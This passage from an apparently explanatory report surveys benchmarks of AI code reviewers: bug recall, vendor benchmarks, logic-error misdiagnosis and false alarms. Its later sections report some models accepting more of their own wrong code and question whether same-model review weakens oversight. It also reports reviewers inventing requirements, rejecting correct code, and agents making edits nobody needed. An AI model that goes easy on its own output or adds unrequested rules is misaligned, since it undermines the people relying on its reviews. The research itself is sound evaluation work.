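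Of the 234 tests, 192 check for a particular edit in the source text, and only 42 run the code and check what it does. Claude Code, Codex and PR-Agent each passed 16 of the 42, or 38%. With so few tests, each tool's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 53%.

Two of the researchers read 92 of the AI comments and judged 84% of them useful, so the low scores don't mean that the tools wrote bad comments. The tools mostly raised valid points that the human reviewers hadn't made, and c-CRAB gives no credit for those.

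### Why the scores differ

| | CRBugBench | CR-Bench-v2 | c-CRAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known problems | Bugs from review comments and later fixes | Bugs from later fixes | Human review comments, including many that aren't about bugs |
| Reviewers | Ten models, up to Claude Opus 5 | Four models, up to GPT-5.2, and Gemini Code Assist | Claude Code, Codex, Devin and PR-Agent |
| Context | Full repository, with tools to search and run code | Diff and description only, except for Gemini Code Assist | Full repository |
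| What counts as a catch | AI judges match one of the top five findings to the bug | An AI judge matches any comment to the bug | A coding agent's edits, guided by the review, pass a test |
| Best single result | 71.9% | 33.7% | 32.1% |

One model, GPT-5-mini, was tested on both CRBugBench and CR-Bench-v2. All the bugs in CR-Bench-v2 come from later fixes, so the fair comparison is with the half of CRBugBench whose bugs do too. GPT-5-mini caught 33.4% of the bugs in that half and 33.7% of those in CR-Bench-v2. The close match is partly luck, since the tasks and tools differed, but it suggests that the two benchmarks' results are broadly consistent.

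Most of the gap between 33% and 72% seems to come from differences between the models. On the bugs in CRBugBench that were found later, GPT-5-mini has a recall of 33.4% and Opus 5 has a recall of 64.2%. Including the easier half, the bugs that people caught in review, raises Opus 5's recall to 71.9%.

Access to context probably also affects how many bugs a reviewer catches. Agents in CRBugBench could open other files and run code, but the eight agents in CR-Bench-v2 could not. Trębacz and colleagues found that this kind of access improved OpenAI's reviewer, though nobody has tested its effect on these bugs.

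Errors in tracing bugs may also lower the scores in CR-Bench-v2. In CRBugBench, the extra check removed 37% of the pairings that git blame had produced. Pereira and colleagues kept only bugs that led back to a single pull request, but did not check whether that pull request had introduced the bug. If some bugs came from elsewhere, a reviewer would have had little chance of finding them in the change.

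The c-CRAB score is low mainly for other reasons. The tools it tested could explore the code, but many of the human comments they were scored against concerned design or maintainability, and a tool got credit only if its review led the coding agent to much the same solution as the human reviewer's. Because c-CRAB measures agreement with human reviewers, its 32.1% is a poor estimate of how many bugs an AI reviewer catches.

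### Datadog's past incidents

Many of the bugs in these benchmarks did little harm. Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, tested the AI reviewer Codex on changes that had contributed to production incidents. It reconstructed the original pull requests, had Codex review them, and asked the engineers responsible for each incident whether the comments would have made a difference.

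They said yes in more than ten cases, or roughly 22% of the incidents, according to OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026). That implies about 50 incidents. All the changes had already passed code review, so people had missed these problems, as they had missed the later-found bugs in CRBugBench.

Preventing a fifth of such incidents would be valuable, but OpenAI sells Codex and published the result to promote it. The engineers also already knew what had gone wrong when they read the comments, and a vague warning looks much more helpful in hindsight than it would have at the time. OpenAI doesn't report how many other comments Codex made on the same changes, or whether engineers would have noticed the important ones.

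Datadog's 22% is far below Opus 5's 64.2% on later-found bugs, but the Datadog test was harder to pass. A comment had to be good enough to have changed the outcome, whereas on CRBugBench it only has to describe the bug. The Datadog test also took place before February 2026, when recall on CRBugBench began to rise sharply.

### Vendors' own benchmarks

Companies that sell AI reviewers publish many benchmarks of them. *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins* (Jai, 2026), a survey of these benchmarks written for DeepSource, itself a vendor, found that each company came first in its own benchmark.

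In the best-known case, Greptile took 50 bug fixes from five open-source projects for its *AI Code Review Evaluation (2025)* and recreated the pull requests that had introduced the bugs. Its own product caught 82%, and the next best, Cursor, caught 58%. False alarms didn't affect the score. Jai reports that when Augment Code, a competitor, ran its own evaluation on the same five projects, Augment's product came first and Greptile's scored 45%. Greptile's two scores aren't directly comparable because Augment had expanded and corrected the list of bugs.

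Tenki, another vendor, later rescored Greptile's saved comments. Elsayed's *How we benchmark AI code reviewers* describes how Tenki listed 122 bugs in the same 50 pull requests and had AI models judge which ones each tool had caught. Tenki's product caught the most, with 84 bugs, while Greptile caught 44. But Tenki had identified some of the extra bugs itself, and its own reviews were from April 2026, nine months after Greptile's. About two thirds of Tenki's comments matched no bug on the list.

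Elsayed also gives the number of pull requests in which each tool caught at least one bug. Greptile, which ran the original test, had credited itself with catching the target bug in 41 of the 50 pull requests. Tenki's judges credited it with catching at least one bug in only 31, although there were now more bugs to find. For the other four tools, the two counts differ by three or fewer. Greptile may have judged its own comments generously, or Tenki's judges may have been too hard on a competitor.

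Martian, which makes none of the tools it ranks, launched an independent test called Code Review Bench in February 2026. Eisenkot (2026) announced in *Baz #1 in Precision in independent Code Review Bench* that his company's product led on precision. According to Qodo's *AI code review benchmarks*, CodeRabbit promotes its first place in the part of the test that tracks reviews of public pull requests. Qodo ranked second overall and used the heading "Qodo Leads When it Counts" for its account of the results.

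That part of Martian's test measures how often developers act on a tool's comments, not recall. The tools also reviewed different projects, so their ranking may reflect who uses each tool as much as how well it works.

### Newer models

The strongest model in CRBugBench, Opus 5, dates from July 2026. CodeRabbit's *GPT-6 Astra review* (2026) reports that a later model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, caught about 22% more labelled bugs than Opus 5. On harder reviews, where the bug involved several files, Astra caught 33% more. These gains are relative, so a reviewer that caught 50 bugs overall with Opus 5 would catch about 61 with Astra.

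In another CodeRabbit test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 caught 64 of 105 known problems, a recall of 61.0% (Flores and Vijay, 2026, *Fable 5.1 review*). Only 37.3% of its comments were valid, according to the AI judge. Recall fell to 57.1% when the model had more time to reason, but a difference of four problems could easily be chance.

CRBugBench and CodeRabbit's own tests disagree about whether Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol catches more bugs. CodeRabbit builds its reviewer on models from several companies, so it has no obvious reason to favour one of them. On CRBugBench, Yang and colleagues found that Opus 5 caught 71.9% of the bugs and Sol caught 57.3%. For CodeRabbit's tests, Flores and Vijay list recall of 69.7% for Sol and 55.2% for Opus 5, although they warn that the two models were tested with different setups. The Astra comparison also puts Sol well ahead of Opus 5, since Astra led Sol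 by only about 4%.

The software around the models may explain the reversal. In CRBugBench, each model could explore the repository without a time limit, and Opus 5 typically took about twice as many steps as Sol. CodeRabbit's system controls more of the process, and in the Fable 5.1 test it called the model only about twice per review to examine files. A model that does well by searching at length would lose much of its advantage in that system. A team choosing a model would do better to test it on bugs from its own history, inside the review tool it plans to use.

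## Why subtle logic errors are missed and correct code is flagged

AI reviewers do not yet catch subtle logic errors reliably. In the hardest realistic test so far, the four best models found 62% to 70% of them, and the other four found fewer than half. AI reviewers also report bugs in correct code, though newer models do this much less than early studies suggested.

### Logic errors in SecPRBench

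The figures on logic errors come from SecPRBench, an October 2026 benchmark. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 265 real changes that introduced a security vulnerability or, in seven cases, failed to remove one. (This is a different team from the one behind CRBugBench.) The changes come from nine large C, C++ and Rust projects, including Firefox, OpenSSL and V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. For most of the changes, the researchers confirmed the bug by running the same attack on three versions of the code. The attack had to fail before the change, work after it, and fail again once the bug was repaired.

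Each AI agent got the diff, the commit message and the rest of the code, with instructions to look for security problems. An AI judge credited a finding only if it explained the actual cause of the vulnerability. Recall ranged from 32.5% for MiniMax M3 to 78.1% for Grok 4.6.

On average, the eight models found 73.1% of the memory-safety flaws, where a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't, and 51.5% of the logic errors. Grok 4.6 did best on logic errors too, finding 69.8%. All eight models missed the same 23 vulnerabilities. Thirteen of these were logic errors, or 15% of the logic errors in the benchmark, compared with 6% of the other vulnerabilities.

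Some of this gap may be due to V8 rather than to logic errors themselves. About a third of the logic errors come from V8, where the agents did worst overall, with an average recall of 45.2%. Outside V8, every agent still found a smaller share of the logic errors than of the memory-safety flaws, by 4 to 22 percentage points. Several of these differences could be chance, and the agents' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they all reviewed the same bugs. The gap is probably real, but smaller than the averages suggest.

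It would also make sense for logic errors to be harder for a model to detect. A model can learn to recognise code that uses memory after freeing it, because this is wrong in any program, but giving no discount to customers at membership level 2 is wrong only because this shop promised them 10%.

Models are quickly getting better at finding logic errors. With the same tool and reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol found 43.0% of the errors and its successor, GPT-6 Sol, found 67.4%.

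### The right file and the wrong bug

One of the vulnerabilities is in Wasmtime, which runs programs in a format called WebAssembly. These programs store some of their data in numbered tables. Suppose a program imports one table and defines two of its own, A and B. If Wasmtime numbers all the tables from zero, the imported table is 0, A is 1 and B is 2. If it numbers only the program's own tables, A is 0 and B is 1.

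A developer changed the code that fills a table so that it took the second kind of number. But the change left out one caller, in a part of Wasmtime called Winch, which still counted every table. On a request to fill A, Winch passed 1, and Wasmtime filled B instead. On a request to fill B, Winch passed 2, which matched no table, and Wasmtime crashed. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-34946 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, an attacker could only change the wrong table or crash the host.

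The diff looks correct because the changed code is consistent with the new way of counting. To find the bug, a reviewer has to check every caller of this code and notice that one still passes the old kind of number. A general warning that the number might be out of range earns no credit in SecPRBench, even if it points to the right call.

The eight agents missed a vulnerability 779 times in total. In 68% of these cases, the agent reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but described a different fault. The agent failed to open any of the relevant files in fewer than 2% of cases, which is unsurprising because the diff nearly always includes them.

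A nine-line change to curl, a tool for transferring data, shows that AI reviewers can comment on the right file and still misdiagnose the bug. The change left a request pointing to memory that the program would free when the connection closed. All eight agents commented on the file. Four said the program never freed the memory, which is almost the opposite problem, and the three GPT models described a logic bug.

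Yihan Yang and colleagues didn't recheck all of these rejected findings by hand, so some may have been wrongly rejected. But they also had the agents review repaired versions of the changes. Where agents had missed the vulnerability in this way, 89% of the reviews of the repaired version still reported something in a relevant file, which suggests that many of the original comments had little to do with the vulnerability.

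The Wasmtime bug suggests how such comments may affect human reviewers, which SecPRBench didn't test. Suppose an AI reviewer warns that the table number might be out of range, and the code's author adds a check that the table exists. This stops the crash when Winch passes 2. But when Winch passes 1, the table exists, so the check succeeds and Wasmtime still fills the wrong table. The author has fixed the problem the comment described, and a human reviewer who sees the comment marked as resolved has less reason to look at this code again.

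A wrong diagnosis can also help by drawing attention to the right few lines. An engineer who knows Wasmtime well might look into the warning and notice the real problem. To do so, the engineer has to treat the comment as a place to start looking, which takes more time than checking whether it is correct.

### Why agents misdiagnose bugs

CRBugBench shows a similar pattern in ordinary bugs. The best agent caught 71.9% of the known bugs. Across six leading models, Yang and colleagues found that the agent opened the faulty file in 95.6% of reviews, commented on it in 80.2%, and identified the bug in 56.2%. By these figures, the agent had commented on the right file in about 55% of the reviews where it missed the bug.

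Yang and colleagues then estimated how each feature of a change affects the odds of catching a bug, holding the others constant. An agent that caught 70% of the bugs in changes of average size would catch about 58% in changes one standard deviation larger. Each additional kind of content in a change, such as tests or configuration files alongside the main code, would lower a 70% detection rate to about 65%.

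Agents also did worse on changes meant to fix a bug. An agent that caught 70% of the bugs in new features would catch about 55% in bug fixes of similar size. The researchers suggest that the agent focuses on whether the fix works and gives less attention to what else it might break.

Whether the bug was visible in the diff had the largest effect on detection. If an agent caught 70% of the visible bugs, it would catch only about 47% of otherwise similar bugs that required looking outside the diff. In SecPRBench, average recall was 69.6% when one file was enough to explain the vulnerability and 38.5% when it took five or more. *From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied AI reviewers over several rounds of review and found the same weakness. In a sample of missed defects, it attributed 23.4% to interactions between distant parts of the code and 22.3% to a failure to understand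 what the code was supposed to do.

Sometimes the missing information isn't in the code. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, planted defects in pull requests to ten open-source projects and told three Claude models to review the changes and fix any problems. When the defect was visible in the code, such as a renamed function that other code still called by its old name, each model fixed it in at least 14 of 15 runs. When the change broke a rule about how the project was organised, the models succeeded in only 5 to 19 of 45 runs. When a checker for those rules reported each violation, they succeeded in 35 to 45 of 45. Wynter's company sells the checker, which is a reason for some caution about the size of that improvement, but the models' trouble with unstated rules fits the results from CRBugBench, where only 22.8% of the bugs in private code were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1%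 in open-source code.

A reviewer may also need to know how outside software behaves. Yihan Yang and colleagues give the example of a Firefox flaw that let a compromised process get excessive access from a more privileged one. To catch it, a reviewer would have to understand both Firefox's code and how Windows controls access to resources.

Agents also rely too heavily on what authors write. In one CRBugBench task, from the browser-testing tool Selenium, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request description both described it as working as intended. In a task from the search engine Elasticsearch, Claude Opus 5 treated the faulty line as correct and checked the rest of the file against it. An agent could miss the online shop's discount bug in the same way if the author wrote "10% for levels 2 to 4" in the description and the agent assumed the code did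 this.

Running the function for a level-2 customer would quickly show whether it works correctly, but agents rarely run code. Opus 5, the best model in CRBugBench, ran code in 9.7% of its turns (a turn is one step of the agent's work), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.9%. Across all models, reading and searching took up 75% of turns.

Opus 5 did find a few bugs this way that other models missed. In a task from yt-dlp, a video downloader, it retrieved archived web pages and ran the changed code on nine of them. The code found the video's identifier on only two. Hardly anyone would do this much work for a routine code review.

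Running code helps only if the agent chooses a test that would reveal a bug. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) gave AI reviewers each short program's output for the examples in its written requirements. This lowered the share of correct programs they rejected by 1.5 percentage points and the share of buggy programs they accepted by 0.5 points. These gains are small, probably because subtle bugs tend to affect cases that the examples leave out.

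### What helped, and what it cost

Yang and colleagues tried several ways to improve the same models' performance on CRBugBench. Yihan Yang and colleagues tested two tools built for security review on SecPRBench.

| What changed | Model | Change in recall | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt asks for more comprehensive findings | GPT-5.6 Sol | +5.3 points | 10% lower |
| Prompt asks for more comprehensive findings | Claude Opus 5 | About −1 point | 7% higher |
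| Another agent improves the first review | GPT-5.6 Sol | +2 points | 2 times |
| An agent merges five separate reviews | GPT-5.6 Sol | +4.7 points | 5.6 times |
| A lead agent assigns parts of the work to others | GPT-5.6 Sol | +1 point | 3.6 times |
| Maximum reasoning instead of low | GPT-5.6 Luna | +21 points | 23 times |
| Anthropic's Defending Code tool | Claude Opus 5.5 | +7.7 points | About 10 times |
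| OpenAI's Codex Security tool | GPT-5.6 Sol | −8.3 points | 5 times |

Changing the prompt was the best value. The new prompt, which also encouraged the agent to explore further, helped both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 already produced long lists, and the new prompt lengthened them from about six findings per change to ten, but its top five findings caught no more bugs. A prompt that helps one model may therefore only give reviewers more to read with another.

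When a lead agent divided the work among several agents, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 6 percentage points more of the bugs that people had found only after the merge, but almost 4 points fewer of those that human reviewers had caught. Dividing the work may help with bugs that involve distant code, though the researchers didn't establish why the results differed.

More reasoning made the biggest difference, raising Luna's recall from about 36% to 57%. It also increased the cost 23-fold, but Luna is a cheap model, at roughly 62 cents per review even on the high setting used in the main comparison.

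The two security tools had opposite effects. Codex Security often returned no findings at all, so it missed many vulnerabilities that the same model found without the tool. Anthropic's tool reported more, with an average of 8.4 findings per change instead of 2.5. It caught six vulnerabilities that none of the eight ordinary agents had found, but each was in a report with at least 14 findings, so a tired developer could easily stop reading before reaching it.

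Switching to a newer model was better value than any of these. On SecPRBench, GPT-6 Sol caught 76.2% of the vulnerabilities for an estimated $0.60 per review, while GPT-5.6 Sol caught 55.8% for $0.74.

Yang and colleagues also recommend splitting unrelated work into separate pull requests and giving the agent written knowledge about the project. They didn't test either recommendation, but both address causes of error they measured.

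### Rejecting correct code

The benchmarks above measure missed bugs. Measuring how often reviewers flag correct code requires programs known to be correct. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) used three existing collections of short Python programming tasks. Each task had a written requirement, a correct program and a buggy one. The AI reviewer saw one program at a time and had to say whether it met the requirement.

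Five models used as reviewers, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rejected an average of 41.9% of correct programs when the prompt asked only for a yes or no. When the prompt also asked them to explain any problem and fix it, they rejected 60.7%. The extra instructions reduced the share of buggy programs they accepted, but only from 11.5% to 7.9%.

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 of the mistaken explanations by the reason given. In 48%, the model claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which it would fail. In another 14%, it added a requirement of its own. For example, it might reject the discount function for not handling negative membership levels, which the shop doesn't have. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

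The longer prompt may have this effect because asking for a fix implies that something needs fixing. A reviewer with these rates would be useless, but they turned out to be a poor guide to current models.

Farrag repeated the experiment in November 2026 with six newer models, mostly small and cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. With the same programs and scoring, the models rejected 14.9% of the supposedly correct programs when asked only for a verdict and 20.3% when also asked for an explanation and a fix.

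Farrag also found serious problems with the original test. In the largest collection, the code meant to confirm that each program was correct never ran the tests. The collection's 533 pairs covered only 91 different requirements, so one faulty program could count against a model several times. After Farrag checked the programs with stronger tests and added Java versions of some tasks, the rates were 10.6% and 16.0%.

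Even then, many of the remaining "correct" programs had bugs. Farrag examined every one that a reviewer had rejected under the longer prompt and confirmed defects in 39 more. A reviewer had named the defect in 29 of them. Once Farrag corrected the labels, the models rejected 3.7% of correct programs when asked for a verdict alone and 5.9% when asked to explain and fix. The longer prompt still caused more false alarms, but the difference was about 2 percentage points instead of 19.

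A rate of 5.9% can still produce many false alarms if most changes are correct, and the share of rejections that are false alarms grows as a team's code improves. Suppose 10 out of 100 programs have a bug. At Farrag's rates, the reviewer would reject nearly all of these 10 and about five of the 90 correct ones, so about one rejection in three would be wrong. If only one program in 100 had a bug, the reviewer would reject that one and about six correct ones, so about six rejections in seven would be wrong.

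Acting on a false alarm can also break working code. Farrag tested 121 "fixes" that the models had proposed for correct programs, and 35 failed the tests or didn't run. These counts exclude programs that later proved defective.

Jin and Chen suggest using the reviewer's proposed fix to check its rejection. Their filter runs the original program and the fixed version on the same tests. It overturns the rejection if both pass and behave identically, because the fix was unnecessary, or if the original passes and the fix fails. If the original fails and the fix passes, the rejection stands. On one of the collections whose tests did run, the filter reduced the average rate of wrong rejections from 54.8% to 16.3%. In Farrag's experiment, it reduced the rate from 12.5% to 8.6%, a smaller gain because the newer models made fewer mistakes before filtering.

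### Evidence from hardware review

In November 2026, *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) ran a similar test on hardware designs written in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Twelve models reviewed 114 pairs of modules. Simulations had already confirmed that one module in each pair was correct and the other was buggy.

Eleven of the twelve models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs. Their rates of rejecting correct modules varied far more, from 1.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 58.8% for GPT-4.1. Together, the twelve models made 325 wrong rejections and missed 59 bugs. Some models misapplied a Verilog rule, while others invented timing requirements or objected to legal code.

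The order of the verdict and the reasoning mattered. The standard prompt asked for the verdict first, and in 15 responses the model gave a verdict and then argued for the opposite one. Gemma 4, for example, declared a module correct, then worked through its logic and concluded that it was buggy. Asking three of the weaker models to trace the logic before giving a verdict raised their accuracy by 11 to 16 points, but asking them to trace it afterwards didn't help.

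Taking a majority vote over five answers from the same model didn't help either, because the five answers were identical for more than 93% of the modules.

Mahmud also compared real bugs, written by AI models, with artificial ones made by changing a single detail in correct code. On the same 42 designs, the reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 artificial ones. If the same is true of software, tests that plant simple bugs will make AI reviewers look better than they are.

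We can infer little about ordinary code review from the error rates themselves. The modules were 6 to 134 lines long, and the models saw each one alone, with a full specification and no way to run it. A bug is much easier to find in so little code than in Firefox or Wasmtime, which probably explains why the models missed so few. The models also had to judge every module, although they could abstain. A typical AI reviewer of pull requests reports only the problems it's fairly confident about, and can test suspected problems before posting them.

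The causes are more likely to carry over to software. Models invented requirements for Python programs as well as for circuits, and in both, some models did this far more than others. Having a model reason before it gives a verdict should also help with software, but mainly for cheap models that answer briefly. Models that already reasoned at length gained little from this even in Mahmud's test, and the agents in CRBugBench may also gain little because they work for several minutes before writing any findings.

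There is some evidence of the same problem in real software projects. Wynter's test included five pull requests with no planted defects. When told to review the changes and fix any problems those changes introduced, the models usually edited the code anyway. When the checker reviewed the same pull requests and reported nothing to fix, the models left the code alone. Five pull requests are too few to estimate a reliable rate, but a team that asks an agent to review and fix code in one step should expect some unnecessary edits.

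## When the same model writes and reviews the code

In LeadDev's survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations have AI coding agents review their own code. This may work less well than the recall figures for AI reviewers suggest, because a model that misreads a requirement while writing may misread it again while reviewing. Suppose the online shop's pricing rule had offered 10% off "between levels 2 and 5". A model could take this to mean levels 3 and 4 only, and write the faulty discount condition. If it reads the rule the same way during review, the code will look correct.

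### Why two checks can catch little more than one

Suppose a team's code contains 100 bugs, and reviewers A and B each find 70 of them. If B's misses are independent of A's, B finds 21 of the 30 bugs A missed, and together they find 91. If B misses the same 30 bugs as A, they find only 70. If B finds a third of the bugs A missed, they find 80.

*The Specification as Quality Gate (2026)* argues that a writer and a reviewer from the same model family are close to the worst case, because they share an architecture, training data and reward signal. The writing agent usually tests its work and fixes the bugs it notices, so the bugs left in a pull request are the ones it missed. A reviewer using the same model may be worse at finding those than at finding bugs in general.

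Using a different model to review the code doesn't guarantee that its errors will be independent of the writing model's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models (2025)* found that models tend to make the same errors, especially when the models are accurate or come from the same developer.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, measured a similar overlap by repeating a 1986 experiment on human programmers. They had AI agents write programs to the same missile-defence specification, using 23 models and three programming languages. They ran a million random inputs through each of the 48 programs that passed an initial screening. Two or more programs failed on 429 of these inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

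Having three programs vote on each answer still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, though it would have fallen below one if the programs had failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, which could mislead a reviewer as easily as a writer. The human programmers in 1986 had also tended to fail on the same inputs.

### OpenAI's comparison of AI-written and human-written code

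Codex uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Pull request authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests.

When the researchers tested the reviewer with different computing budgets, it found more of the known bugs in human-written code than in Codex's, and its recall fell faster on Codex's code as the budget shrank. This may be because Codex had already fixed the easier bugs while writing, so the remaining ones took more work to find.

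Trębacz and colleagues concluded that the reviewer was similarly effective on both kinds of code, which suggested that oversight "is not being meaningfully weakened". They acknowledged that they had no clean way to measure this directly and that the two sets of pull requests may differ in other ways. For example, developers may give Codex different tasks from the ones they do themselves.

The evidence for their conclusion is fairly weak. If Codex misses a bug both when writing the code and when reviewing it, it posts no comment, so the bug doesn't affect the 46% figure. The recall test has a similar gap, because it includes only bugs that an earlier AI reviewer had found. OpenAI's data show that a model can find problems worth reporting in its own code, but not how many more a different reviewer would have found.

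### AI reviewers on GitHub

*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) covers 248,641 public pull requests that one AI product wrote and at least one AI product reviewed. In 84% of them, the product that wrote the code also reviewed it. In most of those cases, that product was Copilot.

Copilot, Devin and Amazon Q left 58% to 65% more comments per pull request, on average, when their own product had written the code. Codex left about the same number either way. We might expect fewer comments if AI reviewers went easy on their own product's code. The higher averages, though, came mostly from a minority of pull requests with many comments, and the typical difference was small.

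CodeRabbit's reviewer also commented differently depending on which product had written the code. It labelled 35.0% of its comments on Claude Code's pull requests as suggestions for restructuring working code, but only 10.5% of its comments on Copilot's.

These differences may come from the code rather than the reviewers. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb didn't match the pull requests by size, programming language or project, and they didn't measure whether the comments were correct. They also compared products rather than models. Because two products may use the same model and one product may use several, the data can't show whether models share blind spots.

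### Controlled tests

The largest controlled test is *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, by two Amazon researchers, Cuadron and Gupta (2026). They collected 109 wrong solutions from each of ten models and paired each with a correct solution to the same task by the same model. The ten models then judged all 2,180 solutions without being told which model had written them, and could write and run tests before deciding.

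Some models were much more likely to accept wrong code if they had written it themselves. The three GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong solutions, but 37% to 52% of those by other models. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own and 75% of the others'. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 had smaller gaps of about 5 points, and the remaining four models had no clear gap.

But the GPT models also accepted more of their own correct code, rejecting 14% to 34% of it compared with 45% to 61% of other models' correct code. A GPT model reviewing another model's code would therefore catch more bugs largely because it rejects more code, whether correct or wrong. Across all ten authors, GPT-6 Astra rejected 60% of the wrong solutions and 58% of the correct ones, so its verdicts were nearly useless.

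Even the best model, Opus 5.5, accepted 77% of the wrong solutions and rejected 8% of the correct ones. These results look much worse than those on CRBugBench, partly because Cuadron and Gupta required a verdict on the whole solution instead of a list of possible bugs, and used wrong solutions that the writing agents had submitted as finished. AI models wrote the task descriptions, and people haven't yet checked them, so some "wrong" solutions may be reasonable readings of an unclear request.

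A model's apparent preference for its own code may partly be a preference for a style. *Style, Not Self (2026)* had models choose between two solutions to short programming tasks. When Claude Haiku 4.5 compared its own code with another model's and only one solution included a written description of the function, it chose the documented one 84% of the time. It still chose the documented solution 76% of the time when other models had written both. After the researchers removed such surface differences, they found no significant preference for a model's own code. The test didn't measure bug-finding, so it can't rule out shared blind spots in review.

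*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how review changed the finished code. Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex, using GPT-5.5, wrote solutions to 116 competitive programming problems. Each model then reviewed both sets without running the code and returned a final version of each solution. The table shows the share of solutions that passed hidden tests.

| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | Codex reviews |
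|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Codex gained 13 points from reviewing its own work and 18 from Claude's review, so most of the improvement didn't require a different model. When Codex reviewed Claude's code, it fixed three programs and broke 13 that had worked. The reviewer's ability seems to matter at least as much as whether it is a different model from the writer. Ordinary code review should be less likely to break working code, because the reviewer usually posts comments instead of replacing the program.

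*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether different models find different errors. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 items, split equally among code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and each contained five planted errors. In the main comparison, a Claude review found 56 of the 150 errors and a GPT-5.4 review found 64. Both reviews found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85, or 56.7%.

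If the two reviews had been independent, together they would have found about 96 errors. If Claude had found only errors that GPT-5.4 also found, the total would have been 64. The actual total was about two thirds of the way from 64 to 96.

Two Claude reviews together found only 42.7% of the errors. This suggests a benefit from using a different model, but GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer, since pairing a Claude review with a GPT-5.4 review did not find significantly more errors than two GPT-5.4 reviews.

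Song's scoring may also have favoured GPT-5.4. The program that counted correct findings relied partly on matching Korean words, and 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English. Nobody checked the matches by hand. On the code alone, Claude scored higher than any other model on a measure that combines precision and recall, so a team reviewing code shouldn't expect the 14-point gain Song found overall.

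### One developer's logs

*Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's account of using several models, reports that Codex, Grok or Gemini reviewed a change after Claude 51 times over about five weeks. The other model found a serious bug in 29 of those reviews. Codex and Grok separately found the same bug, which counted a refund twice after a payment request timed out.

These numbers are anecdotal. New code landed between some of the reviews, so some of the bugs weren't there when Claude reviewed the code. One large pull request accounted for 12 of the 29 reviews that found a serious bug, and all the serious bugs came from about ten changes. Claude's reviews ran at medium effort. A small model extracted the counts, which paddo only spot-checked, and Claude itself decided which findings were real.

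The logs also don't include a second Claude review of the same changes for comparison. A second review might have found some of the bugs, so we can't tell how many required a different model.

Some of paddo's other results suggest that certain mistakes persist from run to run. On one coding task, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. On another task, every model failed.

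### Fresh context, different prompt or different model

Starting a review in a new session removes the conversation in which the model wrote the code. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this by having models rate code patches for correctness. In a new conversation, a working patch scored higher than a broken one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model had written the patch earlier in the same conversation, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in a single response.

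Simply telling the model that it had written the code had little effect. The damage seems to come from the surrounding conversation, which is easy to remove by starting a new session. However, Song found a much smaller benefit from doing this, and it wasn't statistically significant.

A new session can't remove every mistake the writer and reviewer share. Cuadron and Gupta's reviewers all worked in new sessions and didn't know who had written the code, yet several accepted more of their own wrong solutions.

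A different prompt can direct the same model towards different problems, such as security holes or unusual inputs. Song tested a simpler change, withholding the original request so that the reviewer had to judge the work by itself. Scores rose by 2 to 3 points for the two weaker models and barely changed for GPT-5.4. Song didn't test whether these differences were significant.

New information may help more than new wording. A clear written rule that level 2 gets 10% would let even the same model notice the discount error. Cuadron and Gupta tested even simpler outside information in projects of 20 successive tasks. After each failed task, they told the agent only that its work had failed verification and gave it one chance to repair the code. Agents completed 59% of the projects with this message and 51% without it. Restarting in a fresh session without the message didn't help.

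A different model is more likely to catch a mistake that the writing model makes every time, but it also makes its own mistakes. In Song's experiment, the other models sometimes reported that real tools or features didn't exist, perhaps because those weren't in their training data. About a quarter of the second-model findings in paddo's logs were wrong.

A weak second model may add little. In Song's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than a review by Claude in a fresh session. A fresh session with a strong model is probably a sensible default for routine changes. A review by a second strong model is easier to justify for a payment system, where one missed bug can be expensive, provided someone checks its findings before changing the code.

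## What authors and fixing agents do with the comments

After an AI reviewer posts its findings, the pull request's author can change the code, reply that a finding is wrong, or ignore it. Companies often judge a reviewer by its acceptance rate, the share of its comments after which the author changes the code. Some teams now leave this work to a fixing agent, which reads the comments and edits the code.

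### Why companies count accepted comments

To measure acceptance rate on live work, a company needs only the comments and the edits that followed, which code-hosting sites already record. Unlike recall and precision, acceptance rate doesn't require knowing where the bugs are.

However, a reviewer can have a high acceptance rate and still be bad at finding bugs. Suppose two AI reviewers check the same pull requests from the online shop. Reviewer A leaves ten comments. Seven suggest clearer names or better documentation, and the authors accept them all. They also accept an eighth comment, which is wrong. They reject the other two, including a correct warning about a rare crash, which the author misread. Reviewer A's acceptance rate is 80%.

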